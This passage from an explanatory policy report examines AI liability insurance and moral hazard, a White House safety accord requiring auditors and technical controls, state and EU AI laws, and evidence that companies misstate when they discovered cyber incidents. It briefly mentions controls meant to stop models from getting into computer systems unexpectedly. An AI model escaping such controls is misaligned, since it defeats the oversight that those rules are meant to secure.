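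Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than they encourage. Insurers can make the customer bear part of each loss, inspect its operations, require certain safety practices, or refuse to pay if it breaks the terms. Some have also funded safety research. But insurers have also failed to control moral hazard, and some have encouraged customers to comply only superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

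Trout's employer underwrites AI insurance and would benefit if more AI companies had to buy coverage, although Trout says the employer did not fund the research.

### When liability and insurance fail

Liability gives a company too little reason to be careful when the damage could exceed its assets. A start-up with $20 million can lose only $20 million, however much harm its agent does. If the chance of a $300 million disaster rises by one percentage point, the expected harm rises by $3 million, but the owners' expected loss rises by only $200,000. The start-up also has little reason to buy $300 million of insurance voluntarily, since most of the cover would protect other people. A company too important to fail would also have less reason to be careful if it expected a government rescue.

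Insurers also need to estimate the risk. They have long records of factory fires but few of agents' failures, and a developer's update can change how an agent behaves overnight. One fault could affect thousands of companies that use the same model, so an insurer might face all their claims at once. It may therefore refuse to cover the worst cases or charge everyone a similar price. A flat premium would give the retailer no reason to keep its safeguards. The link between earnings pressure and workplace injuries was weaker where premiums responded more to claims.

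Insurers can be short-sighted as well. They collect premiums now and pay for rare disasters later, so an insurer that charges too little can gain customers and look profitable for years. Trout notes that some insurers have underpriced risks to win business. A listed insurer with its own profit target may be especially tempted to underprice, although Trout's examples don't show this.

Trout proposes requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic harm, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally, a single specialized insurer owned by its customers would provide the cover, so it would not have to undercut competitors or impress outside shareholders. Its members would pay for one another's disasters, so each would want the others to be careful. But they might also agree on lenient standards that suit them all. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with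 an insurer it owns that covers no one else, because the developer would still bear the risk.

The proposal would do less for the retailer. Trout expects insurance to add little safety for small risks and for harm to a company's own customers, because customers can already punish the company by leaving. Insurance looks most useful for large accidents that hurt people who never chose to deal with the company.

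### What current AI rules would reveal

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, and in December they agreed on deadlines for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has promised to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the controls should stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

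The commitments are voluntary, and Duball describes the approach as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitments set no date for the auditors to finish, and none of the dated ones requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

State laws are binding but cover only developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, if they change it significantly, to publish the new version and explain why. That could reveal that a developer weakened its written rules, but not that it gave testers less time under the same rules. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits, which have the best chance of finding weaker testing.

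The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws with substantial duties for deployers. Companies that use "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, must monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most of them until December 2027.

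| Rule | Who has to follow it | Main dates | Would it reveal a cut made to reach a target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, as developers, voluntarily | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | Only if an auditor finds it and the company or the government makes it public |
| California SB 53 | Large developers | In force since January 2026 | Possibly, if the company changes its published framework |
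| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | January 1, 2027 | Rarely, unless it leads to a serious incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Possibly, if auditors test how the safeguards work |
| EU AI Act, deployer duties | Deployers of high-risk AI | December 2, 2027 for most uses | Only if a regulator inspects or a serious incident occurs |

None of the rules in the table would normally apply to the retailer's refund agent. The retailer is not a developer, and handling refunds is not a high-risk use under the EU law. Even an auditor who found that the retailer had cut reviewers since last year would not know whether a profit target was the reason without comparing the date of the cut with the company's profit forecasts.

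### Deadlines and false discovery dates

Several of these laws also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Large developers have 15 days in California and will have 72 hours in New York. Experience with data breaches suggests that some companies will misstate when they learned of an incident.

Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, examined 250 significant cyber incidents that companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021. US state laws require companies to announce data breaches promptly, and regulators often rely on the discovery date the company gives. Lin and She could not observe the true discovery date, so they looked for unusual share sales by company insiders. Sales rose sharply in the ten trading days before the reported discovery and then returned to normal. In 24% of the incidents, insiders made extra sales before the reported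 date, averaging about $1 million. The sellers avoided a 4.8% fall in the share price over the following 180 days.

This suggests that some managers already knew of the breach. The evidence is indirect because insiders sell shares for many reasons, and a few may have heard rumors before the company confirmed anything. But companies attacked in the same period had more of these sales than similar companies that had no breach. The pattern was also more common when the incident was severe and the company faced a reporting deadline, and less common where internal controls were strong or litigation risk was high.

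Lin and She found that the suspicious companies tended to report near the end of the permitted period and to describe their repairs in more detail, so some may have wanted time to fix the fault before attackers learned of it, rather than wanting to deceive investors. A very short deadline can therefore make reports faster but less honest.

For AI agents, a log that staff cannot alter would help because it could record when the first alarm sounded and who saw it. A company would then find it harder to claim it discovered the problem a week later. The log would not help if the company had switched the alarm off to save money. Such a company could truthfully report a late discovery, and a deadline that starts only at discovery would not penalize it for failing to look.
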